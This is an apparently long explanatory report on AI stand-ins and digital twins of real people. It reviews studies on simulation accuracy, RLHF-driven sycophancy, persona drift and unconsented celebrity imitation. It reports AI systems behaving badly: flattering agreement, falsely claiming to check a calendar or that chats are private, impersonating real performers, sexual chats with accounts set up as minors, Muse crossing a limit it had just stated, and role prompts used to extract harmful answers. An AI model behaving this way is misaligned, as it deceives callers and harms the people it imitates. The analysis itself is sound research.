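Giving everyone the most common answer, without using any information about the individual, earns a normalised score of 75 per cent. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a simulation closes. A simulation based on the interview closes half the gap, (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3). One based on both the interview and survey answers closes about two-thirds, and one based on demographic details closes about a twentieth.

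Interviewing the person also helped more than upgrading the model. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 added about 4 percentage points on average, while replacing demographic details with an interview added 9. A builder with an old model and little information about the person would probably gain more from a two-hour interview than from a newer model.

Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's values without showing how those values translate into behaviour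 when money or reputation is at stake. This is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent negotiate for someone, even if it describes the person's principles well.

The simulations had to answer every question. The researchers estimated that the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the remaining half, a good stand-in might have abstained if allowed. Three of the researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

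### Questions unlike those in the record

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public data set of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In its first test, digital twins built from these answers were 72 per cent accurate on answers withheld from them. The participants were about 82 per cent consistent with themselves, so the normalised figure is 88 per cent. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because an answer close to the person's earned partial credit. The test also didn't compare the twins with simulations that had only demographic details.

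Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and then the new questions. The researchers scored its replies with

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale,

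so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

Random answers scored 0.629 on average. The model scored 0.734 with no personal information, 0.746 with 14 demographic details and 0.748 with all 500 of the person's earlier answers. On a seven-point scale, those 500 answers would narrow the gap between the model's answer and the person's from about 1.6 points to about 1.5.

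The personal data helped more with ranking people. Across participants, the correlation between human and twin answers averaged 0.20 with the full data, against 0.15 with demographic details alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics answer 3 for both, and twins based on the full data answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly. This helps a company decide which customers to approach, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to know what Keller thinks, because he isn't comparing her with anyone.

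The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts, more likely to believe that people can be trusted, and more likely to answer correctly when a question had a correct answer. Keller's imaginary endorsement of home working would fit this pattern. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

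One study found an improvement of 12 percentage points over demographics and the other found almost none, which is hard to reconcile. The studies scored answers differently, with Park and colleagues counting exact matches on most survey questions and Peng and colleagues measuring distance. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model Peng's group used. When Park's group checked for the pull towards generic answers, simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the real person's answers 73 per cent of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Peng's group found the reverse.

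The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between Park's results and Peng's. Park's simulations used some answers from a social survey to predict other answers in the same survey, and the interviews covered many of the same parts of life. Peng's twins were asked about new subjects. Personal data didn't improve Park's simulations in the economic games, which were also unlike most of the material the model had been given. A stand-in is therefore likely to do best on subjects the person has discussed often, but a search of the person's old emails might do nearly as well on those subjects.

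### From a thousand people to one

A company that surveys simulated customers can tolerate individual errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would buy a product, and the simulation also predicts 60 buyers. In the worst case, those predicted buyers include all 40 people who wouldn't buy and only 20 who would. The total is then correct even though the simulation is wrong about 80 customers.

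Even an average of individual accuracies, like the 72.8 per cent in the table, leaves open how well a simulation does for any one person. Keller could be at 60 or 85. To find out, somebody has to test her stand-in on questions that she has answered separately. If it matches her on 73 of 100 independent questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

so its long-run accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 82 per cent.

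Accuracy also depends on the question. In Park and colleagues' GPT-4o results, the simulations were right 97 per cent of the time about marital status and 31 per cent of the time about how often someone read a newspaper. They were right 94 per cent of the time about whether a police officer may hit someone for using obscene language, but the correlation between their answers and people's real answers was −0.01. Nearly everyone answers that question the same way, so a simulation could be right without any information about the individual.

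The same could happen with Keller. Suppose she agrees with most chief executives on 75 questions out of 100. A stand-in that always gives the typical executive's answer would be 75 per cent accurate, but wrong on all 25 questions where she disagrees with them, which are the ones for which people most need Keller. Even a colleague might not notice the errors, because each answer would sound reasonable.

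Some people may also be easier to represent than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to be more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An agent may therefore be somewhat more accurate for a chief executive than for a politician whose views are far from the centre.

### More material, and live conversation

The size of the record, which builders often advertise, seems to matter less than one might expect. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, the match rate fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's phrasing, reduced it to 68.7 per cent. So most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full set of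 answers worked about as well. These results concern attitudes, and a stand-in that has to know a particular fact, such as why an office closed, still needs the specific email that explains it.

Personal data can also make a model too confident. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models facts about invented users who were asking for advice. The models fabricated information in 3.7 to 11.7 per cent of replies, compared with 0 to 1 per cent without those facts, and mentioned fewer of the relevant things they did not know. Adding a list of areas the facts might not cover, such as health, money and dependants, reduced fabrication to between 1.7 and 4 per cent. The models were advising users rather than speaking as them, and some, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, are now old. But a builder could easily try the same thing by listing in Keller's system prompt the subjects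 her record doesn't cover.

An agent that answers a questionnaire as the person would may not do the same on a phone call. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls Park's results the strongest evidence available on whether a copy matches its target, but notes that they don't cover live interaction, judgments by people who know the person well, or change over time.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed simulated people about their opinions and then had them talk to each other in pairs. Pairs with similar opinions generally agreed more. But two agents that both strongly liked something reached an average agreement of 4.8 out of 5, while two that both strongly disliked something reached only 2.6. Based on their survey answers, both kinds of pair should have agreed closely. The personas were invented and the models small, with at most 12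 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a commercial stand-in. Still, a builder who has tested a stand-in only on single questions can't assume it will hold the same views through a conversation.

### Delegate or trustee

All of these tests assume that a stand-in should reproduce what the person would say now. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who acts as the people she represents would act, or a trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke argued for trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

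Suppose Keller, after a bad week, would reject a good engineer's request for a sabbatical and regret it a month later. An agent acting as her delegate would reject the request, while one acting as her trustee would approve it or at least delay the decision. The case for the trustee is that people have interests as well as impulses, and few would want an assistant to reproduce their worst moods. The case for the delegate is that Keller can be held responsible for her own decisions, and a system that overrules her while speaking as her takes away that responsibility without telling anyone.

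Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that voter. In one version it gave each option a score u from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores as

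U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the position the model gave without a voter specified. Agreement with that position rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent under the delegate to 92 per cent under the trustee. The shift was especially large for Republican and lower-income voters.

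On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee moved closer to the experts, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But every model's own position already matched the expert view on those subjects, so the shift could reflect either better reasoning about a voter's interests or the same bias towards the model's own opinions. The voters were also fictional, so none of them could say whether the trustee had served them well.

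On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents act as delegates for real people, debating in their absence. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions meant to reflect how that person would see an issue. It can join a debate on its own initiative using only its notes, or interview the user about the topic first.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity of opinions within each debate. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents running on models that users had chosen themselves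 were just as similar.

Varied opinions don't necessarily match what the users think. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who did one may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the results suggest that a model's own opinions can affect its answers even when its job is to repeat someone else's. Asking Keller about a subject before the stand-in has to discuss it is an easy precaution.

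For most stand-ins, the better default is to act as a delegate and give the person's own views, because a caller who hears Keller's voice thinks he is learning Keller's view. Keller can still choose a different approach, as Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, probably did when he designed his own staff hotline, separate from the chief executive's, to apologise quickly. If the model thinks a different answer would serve Keller's interests better, it should suggest that answer to her rather than give it to the caller.

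### Whether "twin" is the right word

Annoni and colleagues object to calling any of these systems a digital twin. The term comes from engineering, where it means a virtual model of a physical object that is continually updated with measurements from that object. By that standard, a car dashboard fed by sensors is a digital twin, but a detailed, static 3D model of the car is not. Engineers can also measure how much the model differs from the object. People may well mistake a talking copy for the person, whereas nobody mistakes a simulated turbine for a real one.

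Annoni and colleagues consider three things that "twin" could mean when the original is a person. The least demanding reading requires only that the system produce answers that the person, or people who know her, would recognise as hers. A stricter reading also requires access to the memories and experience behind those answers, and consistent behaviour across work, family and friendships. The most demanding reading requires conscious experience like hers. They argue that current systems meet none of these standards. To show that systems fail even the least demanding one, they cite the Dennett experiment, gaps in personal data, fabrication, and the fact that people change while a trained model stays the same.

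Some of these criticisms are less damaging than they sound. Few buyers of a business stand-in expect it to be conscious, or to know how Keller behaves with her children. Builders can add new documents without retraining the model, and Kalai and colleagues showed that a system can avoid fabrication by abstaining. The comparison with engineering is harder to answer, because "twin" suggests a connection to the person that doesn't exist. Keller changes her mind in meetings, on walks and in unrecorded conversations, and her stand-in can reflect the change only if someone writes it down.

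Recognition is also a lenient test, because bland answers can fit many people. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, could probably have recognised the bland answers on his own hotline as his, but most of his competitors could probably have recognised them as theirs too.

The best case for the builders rests on test results and on the advantages a stand-in has in real use. With an interview and some survey answers, Opus 5.5 came within 7 percentage points of people's own consistency on questions whose answers it had not seen. An open-weight model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions came within 4.3 points. A working stand-in can have years of documents instead of a two-hour interview, and most callers ask about subjects its owner has covered many times. She can also read the transcripts and correct it. The realistic alternative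 is often an unanswered email or a colleague's guess about what she would want, which nobody expects to be right every time.

This argument is good for routine questions but weaker for new decisions, where personal data improved accuracy little or not at all in Park's economic games and Peng's new studies. Xu and colleagues propose a suitable test, in which the system and the person it represents decide the same cases, all new to the system, from comparable information. The results are then compared with those of an assistant that only knows the person's preferences.

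Keller could run this test in a month. Suppose she decides 50 requests without looking at the stand-in's answers, and it agrees with her on 40. If an ordinary assistant with a one-page list of her preferences agrees with her on 37, the stand-in did only slightly better. Keller should then examine the 13 requests on which she and the ordinary assistant differed, because those are the only ones where the rest of her record could have improved the answer.

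## Why it goes along with whoever is talking to it

An employee phones Maria Keller's AI stand-in and says, "I told the client they'd have it by March. That's all right, isn't it?" Keller would say no, because her engineers need until May, but the stand-in says, "March sounds great, thanks for taking the lead on this." The employee hangs up happy, and Keller, who wasn't on the call, has to disappoint either the client or the engineers.

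Here the stand-in has given the caller the answer he hoped for, not invented a fact about Keller's life. Developers trained its base model to satisfy the user talking to it, but a stand-in has to serve someone who is absent, and the two people often want different things.

### Training on approval

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every reply a score r, usually on the assumption that

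P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(k·r),

where k is larger the harder the developers push.

Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over a candid one in 60 per cent of pairs. The difference in score is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model used to give both replies equally often, it now gives the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time with k = 1, which matches the raters' preference, and 88 per cent of the time with k = 5, which greatly amplifies it.

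This habit of affirming a user's stated or implied view, even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment, is called sycophancy. Real replies vary much more than the two in this example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states more generally that sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies the model could already produce. It traces this to a bias in the raters' choices.

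Raters seem to favor replies that agree with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which people chose sycophantic replies over correct ones at significant rates. It argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because raters must combine many separate judgments into one choice, and agreement is easy to reward. That seems too strong, because developers can try to correct the scores if the bias is predictable, and they can also train models on written principles. Still, simply collecting more ratings might not help, for the reasons the paper gives.

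Stand-ins would have a problem even if raters were unbiased. Raters judge a reply from the user's side of the conversation, and an ordinary chat has no absent third person whose interests they could consider. A rater who knew nothing about Keller's engineers would have no reason to mark down "March sounds great", which is polite, encouraging and not obviously false.

### The Tavus trial

In 2025, James O'Donnell, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried out a replica of himself made with Tavus's technology and about three dozen of his articles. The replica responded enthusiastically to story pitches he would have rejected. It said it was checking his calendar, which it had no access to. It also kept talking and gave the other party no way to end the conversation.

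Tavus partly attributed this to the base model, Meta's Llama, which tends to offer more help than it can deliver. It also pointed to the settings chosen by developers who build on its platform, which determine how a conversation ends and whether a replica can access a calendar.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A developer can connect a calendar, but a missing calendar doesn't explain why the replica claimed to be consulting one. Llama had learned to sound like a helpful assistant, which would say "Let me check." Settings are a more plausible cause of the endless conversations. Unlike O'Donnell, who ends a call because he has other work to do, a chatbot answers every message it gets, so somebody has to tell it when to stop.

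The articles may also have been the wrong material for teaching the replica to judge pitches, because they show only the ideas O'Donnell pursued and not the ones he turned down. A few dozen of his rejection emails might have helped more than three dozen finished stories.

A single accuracy figure could hide the problem. Suppose a reporter accepts 2 pitches out of 50. A replica that accepts 30, including those 2, agrees with him on 22 and gives false hope to 28 people. A replica that rejects everything agrees with him on 48 but is useless. The builder needs to measure separately how often the replica says yes when the person would say no.

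O'Donnell's trial tested one replica on one company's platform, using a Llama model from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how a replica on a current model would respond to the same pitches.

### Instructions against habits

Writing "turn down weak pitches" into the system prompt should help, but it only adds text to the model's input and doesn't change the weights, where the habit of agreeing is stored. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over a user's messages, but *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) cites research showing that models don't reliably follow this priority in some conflicts between instructions.

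Work at Anthropic gives some idea of the tendency the instruction has to overcome. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for replies that show a trait and subtract the average for replies that don't, which gives a direction that corresponds to the trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) called these directions persona vectors and extracted them for traits including sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate. According to *The Assistant Axis*, the vectors can be used to monitor a trait, to strengthen or weaken it, and to detect when fine-tuning has changed a model's character.

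That last use could matter to a builder who fine-tunes a model on Keller's emails. Her emails to clients are probably more accommodating than her remarks in meetings, so the model might learn her courtesy without her firmness. A persona vector might reveal this shift before the agent takes any calls, but the builder would need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

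In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and her colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant, the character a model plays when nobody gives it a role, was only 3 per cent of the way in from the professional end.

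In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to that default included patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive. Sarcastic, petty and irreverent were among the furthest away. When the researchers pushed two pretrained-only models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. So agreeableness probably doesn't come only from approval training. The assistant also seems to be modelled on helpful people in the pretraining text, who tend to be agreeable.

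If this holds for real people, a stand-in for a sarcastic editor needs a much larger shift from the model's default than one for a patient consultant. But the three models in the study did not play real people, were small by current standards, and did no reasoning before they answered.

### How a role weakens

A stand-in that begins a call as Keller may sound less like her by the end. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Persistent Personas?*, using seven models and eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott, the office manager in an American television comedy. They ran conversations of more than 100 rounds and kept the character description in the system prompt throughout. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others consisted of practical requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

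The models got worse at understanding the character's background, imitating its style and staying in character consistently. The decline was steeper with practical requests. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers they gave without a role. Even the longest conversations were well under the maximum length each model could handle, so reaching that limit did not cause the decline.

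This result is unwelcome because most calls to Keller's stand-in would be practical, but it deserves somewhat less weight than it first appears to. Another model scored the replies, and its scores agreed substantially with a human rater's (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Conversations of 100 rounds are also longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real chats, so few callers would talk for that long. The newest commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

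*The Assistant Axis* describes a similar case, in which Qwen 3 32B played an information broker who helped with insider trading. Requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought its activations back to the range of the default assistant, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns. The return to default was welcome there, but in a stand-in for Keller it would remove her bluntness while leaving her voice the same.

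Across many conversations, Lu's group found that the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. So when a role seems to wear out, part of the reason may be that the caller is asking for different things. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Luz de Araujo's group asked the same test questions after conversations of different lengths and still found a decline.

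One common explanation is that the system prompt gets less attention as the conversation grows. A language model draws on earlier tokens in proportions that add up to one. If it spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of s tokens followed by c tokens of conversation would receive

s / (s + c)

of the total. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would receive half after the first 1,000 tokens of talk and a tenth after 9,000, which is about 45 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. Models don't spread their attention evenly, so this is only a picture of the tendency. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds, much sooner than 45 minutes.

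*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also describes a return to the base model's habits as a dialogue grows. Its system compresses a backstory of about 200 tokens into 384 numbers, which most stand-ins don't do. That compression tended to keep someone's broad political leaning but lose the exceptions to it. If long conversations have the same effect on prompts, a stand-in for Keller would lose her exceptions before her best-known positions.

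Emotional conversations pull a model away from its default assistant persona. Lu's group had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to that persona when the subject was coding or writing, and drifted when users described personal troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one case, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever and did not suggest talking to anyone else. A stand-in for Keller could drift in the same way when a caller is upset, and the caller would hear any such promise in Keller's voice.

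The researchers could largely prevent such behaviour by limiting how far the activations moved from the assistant's usual range. On prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers, this limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability. It is doubtful that the method would suit stand-ins, because it keeps the model close to the default assistant, and a good imitation of Keller may need to differ more from that default.

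### Reminding the model who it is

A builder can more easily remind the model of its role during the conversation. Leins and colleagues tested such reminders in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four models that could not see the instructions rated the student's behaviour on an 18-item clinical scale.

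Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 per cent compared with doing nothing. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. Neither worked better when the software waited for signs of drift than when it used a fixed schedule. The most effective method reduced drift by 87 per cent by having another model compare recent behaviour with the student's first few replies and write a specific correction.

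The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the correcting model received the ratings on each of the 18 items and the researchers measured success by the total of those same ratings. Still, the idea is easy to adapt. A second model could send Keller's stand-in a message such as "You have agreed to the last four requests; Keller usually asks what they cost." None of the methods eliminated drift, even with models from 2026.

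Leins and colleagues also cite a finding that models can keep giving stable answers to direct questions about their persona while their spontaneous behaviour drifts. Testing a stand-in by interviewing it may therefore miss the drift. For example, the stand-in may describe Keller as a tough negotiator and then accept the first offer.

Sometimes an agent loses its role because of a software fault. In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service it was using. Paul had been carrying out scheduled checks, and David Fraile Navarro, a health researcher in Sydney, first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had eroded the persona.

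Fraile Navarro found no failures in 46 trials in which the model received the persona in its system prompt on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation. The fault was in the surrounding software, which sent the persona when a session started but left it out when the session resumed, so the model still had the conversation history but not Paul's instructions. When he reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single scheduled check was enough to cause the failure. A lively exchange with a human before the first turn without the persona prevented the failure in all 20 sessions he tried. Restoring the persona fixed all 10 sessions in which he tested it.

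The fault was also hard to see because the agent sometimes resumed normal conversation after a user contradicted it. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 such agents still spoke as Paul. All 17 agents in the comparison group spoke as Paul, though they often mentioned the underlying model too. Other developers independently reported the same fault three months after the incident, and the software now resends the persona by default.

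The equivalent for a stand-in would be a generic assistant that speaks in Keller's voice but has none of her instructions, including any to turn people down. Fraile Navarro's good result with the persona in place is compatible with the gradual weakening that Luz de Araujo's group found, because he measured whether the agent claimed to be Paul in short sessions, and they measured whether it still behaved like the character. So Keller's stand-in could keep calling itself Maria Keller long after it had stopped answering like her.

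### A reassuring answer and a planned apology

Dara Ladjevardian, who co-founded Delphi, links to his replica in his email signature. Before interviewing him, a reporter asked the replica whether Ladjevardian could see their chat. It said that he couldn't and that the conversation was totally private. Ladjevardian himself told her that he could access the chats and said the replica's answer was probably a "bug", according to Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves*.

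The reporter welcomed the answer, but one exchange can't show whether the replica gave it because it was welcome or because it lacked the information and guessed. Either way, someone who believes a chat is private may mention an illness, a job offer or a complaint about a colleague, and the represented person can then read it. Builders should not leave this answer to the model. A fixed sentence about who can read the conversation would be enough.

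Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab points out that an AI clone can take on the identity of someone people already know and trust. This makes its agreement more persuasive. An employee who might discount "great plan" from an ordinary chatbot could start spending money after hearing it in his chief executive's voice.

Some builders want an agreeable stand-in, as David Sandström did for the Klarna hotline that apologised to staff for budget cuts. He told his team that they were probably "quite pissed" with him, and asked them to call the number to get it out of their system instead of sending angry Slack messages, so that meetings could deal with the future. According to Entrepreneur, he called it a "venting machine", and the experiment led to the hotline with Klarna's chief executive.

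The agreeableness gave Sandström, the absent person, what he wanted. His stand-in did what he asked, unlike O'Donnell's replica. It is less clear that the callers were well served. An apology normally means that the person has heard the complaint and regrets something. If Sandström never learned what a particular caller said, she received the words of an apology, but he had neither heard her complaint nor regretted anything in response. Most of the staff presumably understood this, since he had told them what the line was for. A similar line would deceive callers who hadn't been told.

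Agreeableness is a defect when the stand-in gives an answer that the person it represents would refuse to give, or when the other party relies on an agreement that nobody has committed to honoring. A stand-in can apologize for a budget cut without causing either problem. If it says "You'll have the money back next year," it causes both, unless Sandström has decided to return the money. A builder who wants a warm stand-in should therefore let it be as sympathetic about a caller's feelings as the represented person likes, but limit what it says the caller will get to what the record supports.

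Kindness is hard to separate from agreement because callers don't ask for the two separately. An upset employee who hears "you're absolutely right" may reasonably think she has won the argument. "I can see why you're angry, and I haven't changed the decision" is still kind, but training a model on approval can discourage replies like this.

### Replicas for fans

Fans are less able to spot a strange answer from a celebrity's replica than staff are from an executive's, because fans often know the celebrity only through a screen. Many also want something from the replica that the real person would never give.

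Caryn Marjorie, an American influencer, agreed to CarynAI, a paid companion bot with her voice and personality. In 2023 it began having sexual conversations with fans. Marjorie said that nobody had programmed this and that her team was trying to stop it. She had not consented to it, but she wasn't present in the conversations, while the fans who wanted it were. A company that sells companionship also has little commercial reason to make its bot refuse.

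Creators who build AI versions of themselves can face the same pull. Don Allen Stevenson III, who helped Meta demonstrate its tool for making these replicas, said he had trained his on how he responds and how to engage with his audience, according to Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?*. A replica can be both faithful to Stevenson and engaging, but a builder who measures success by conversation length will reward it for going along with whatever the audience says.

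Meta also licensed celebrity voices for its general assistant, Meta AI. Startup Daily's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minor* reports that The Wall Street Journal tested the assistant in 2025 and found that it held sexual conversations with accounts set up for minors, in one case in the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena. Meta called the tests manufactured and said it had added safeguards. Cena had licensed his voice and Meta's model produced the words, but a listener would still have heard him say them. Anyone who licenses a voice therefore has good reason to ask for limits on the words as well.

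### Imitation without consent

In August 2025, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies", according to 444's *Flörtölő chatbotokat kreált a Meta saját mesterséges intelligenciája* (2025), a Hungarian report on the investigation. During several weeks of testing, the bots claimed to be the real performers, often made sexual advances and proposed meetings.

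Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said some bots produced intimate images because the company had failed to enforce its rules. Those rules prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody. Some of the bots had no such label, and Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before Reuters published its report. Labels would not have solved much, because a bot that claims to be the real Taylor Swift contradicts its label in every conversation.

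When software suggests an appointment it can't keep, it can do more harm than when it makes a false statement. Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with mental difficulties died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The bot was a variant of a licensed character that Meta had developed with Kendall Jenner. O'Donnell's replica made a milder version of the same mistake when it offered to check his calendar.

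The real person can be in danger too. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, warned that users may become attached to a bot that looks and talks like a celebrity and claims to be that celebrity. He noted that stalkers are already a serious problem for performers. In InnovationAus' *Taken*, he said well-known artists could sue under state laws protecting a person's name and likeness, but the union also wants federal legislation.

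Some companies assume that people consent unless they object. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, which let users generate AI content from photos and videos on public Instagram accounts and included those accounts automatically. Meta withdrew it within days after protests. Paige Davis, a creator in Los Angeles, found a clip in which another woman's face had replaced hers while her voice, clothes and car remained. It took weeks and thousands of reports from her followers to get it removed, according to LBC's *'My outfit, my voice and my mannerisms were stolen'*. The clip could not hold a conversation, but it shows how much work a person may face to remove content she never agreed to.

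In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can hold a conversation. Clubic's *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* reports that users had downloaded the app more than five million times by the end of that month. On 12 November, 404 Media published tests of Muse by Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, and Samantha Cole, who wrote the article. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) gives the fullest account of these tests outside 404 Media.

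Vanniall posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention, and Muse agreed to play her. When the fan asked it never to say no, Muse refused to turn a real person into someone who consents to anything. Vanniall then suggested a character "inspired" by her, called Vee. Muse replied that it could invent someone with broadly similar traits but could not simply rename Vanniall and keep her identity. It then renamed her and kept her identity anyway. Within a few messages the conversation became sexual, and Muse produced images that closely resembled her, including a necklace that had held her cat's ashes. When she pointed out that this amounted to playing her, Muse agreed.

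Muse stated its limit correctly and then crossed it, like the characters in Zhang's experiments. It also agreed at nearly every step, first with the fan who wanted the scene and then with the woman who objected to it. When Cole repeated the test from a new account with almost no information about her, Muse's conversation became explicit with little prompting, and it made no distinction about "inspired" characters.

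Meta did not respond to these tests but referred 404 Media to an earlier statement that Muse is for adults, who may choose adult conversations in a private setting, and that it "does not block legal adult behaviour". Infobae's *Creadoras de OnlyFans acusan a Meta de permitirle a su IA Muse* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, had distinguished a private talk between an adult and an AI agent from the promotion of services on a social network. Both replies address what a user may do in private but not the woman the agent is imitating.

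Meta intended some of Muse's compliance. In October a Meta spokeswoman had quoted to WIRED an internal instruction telling Muse that adult sexual expression is legal and that it should respect the level of intensity the user chooses. People can disagree about that product decision when the character is invented, but applied to a real person, it gives the user control over what she appears to want. Asked afterwards whether the real Cole would approve of this use of her image, Muse said "probably not".

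## Limiting a stand-in to work topics

Maria Keller could restrict her stand-in to work topics by writing in its system prompt, "Discuss only the company's business. If someone asks about anything else, say that you can only talk about work." The Klarna hotline apparently had a similar rule. This is an obvious safeguard to try because it takes two sentences and no engineering.

The argument for limiting a stand-in to work topics assumes that software can tell work questions from others, that the stand-in will then keep to work questions, and that a stand-in that does so won't do much harm. The reason given for the third assumption is that the damaging answers are those in which the stand-in gives marital advice or takes sides in a war in Keller's voice. Better models have brought the first two assumptions closer to true, but the third is mostly false, however good the model is.

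### What counts as work

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, produced 1,080 invented dialogues for training models to stay on topic. It gives the example of an airline chatbot that has just booked a customer's flight to Miami and whose instructions cover only flight bookings. A request for a good book is plainly off topic, but it is harder to say whether a question about the best beaches near Miami is too.

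The researchers inserted distracting questions into conversations and told models to turn them down. GPT-4 Turbo turned down 74 per cent of the distractions it had generated itself, but only 52.5 per cent of those written by two experts on dialogue systems. The experts' questions were closer in meaning to what the bot had just said. Two-thirds of the generated questions, but only a third of the experts', simply left the permitted subject, for example by asking about the history of the Federal Reserve in a banking chat. The expert set covered only 20 banking conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. Still, a builder who asks a model to write off-topic test questions will probably get easy ones.

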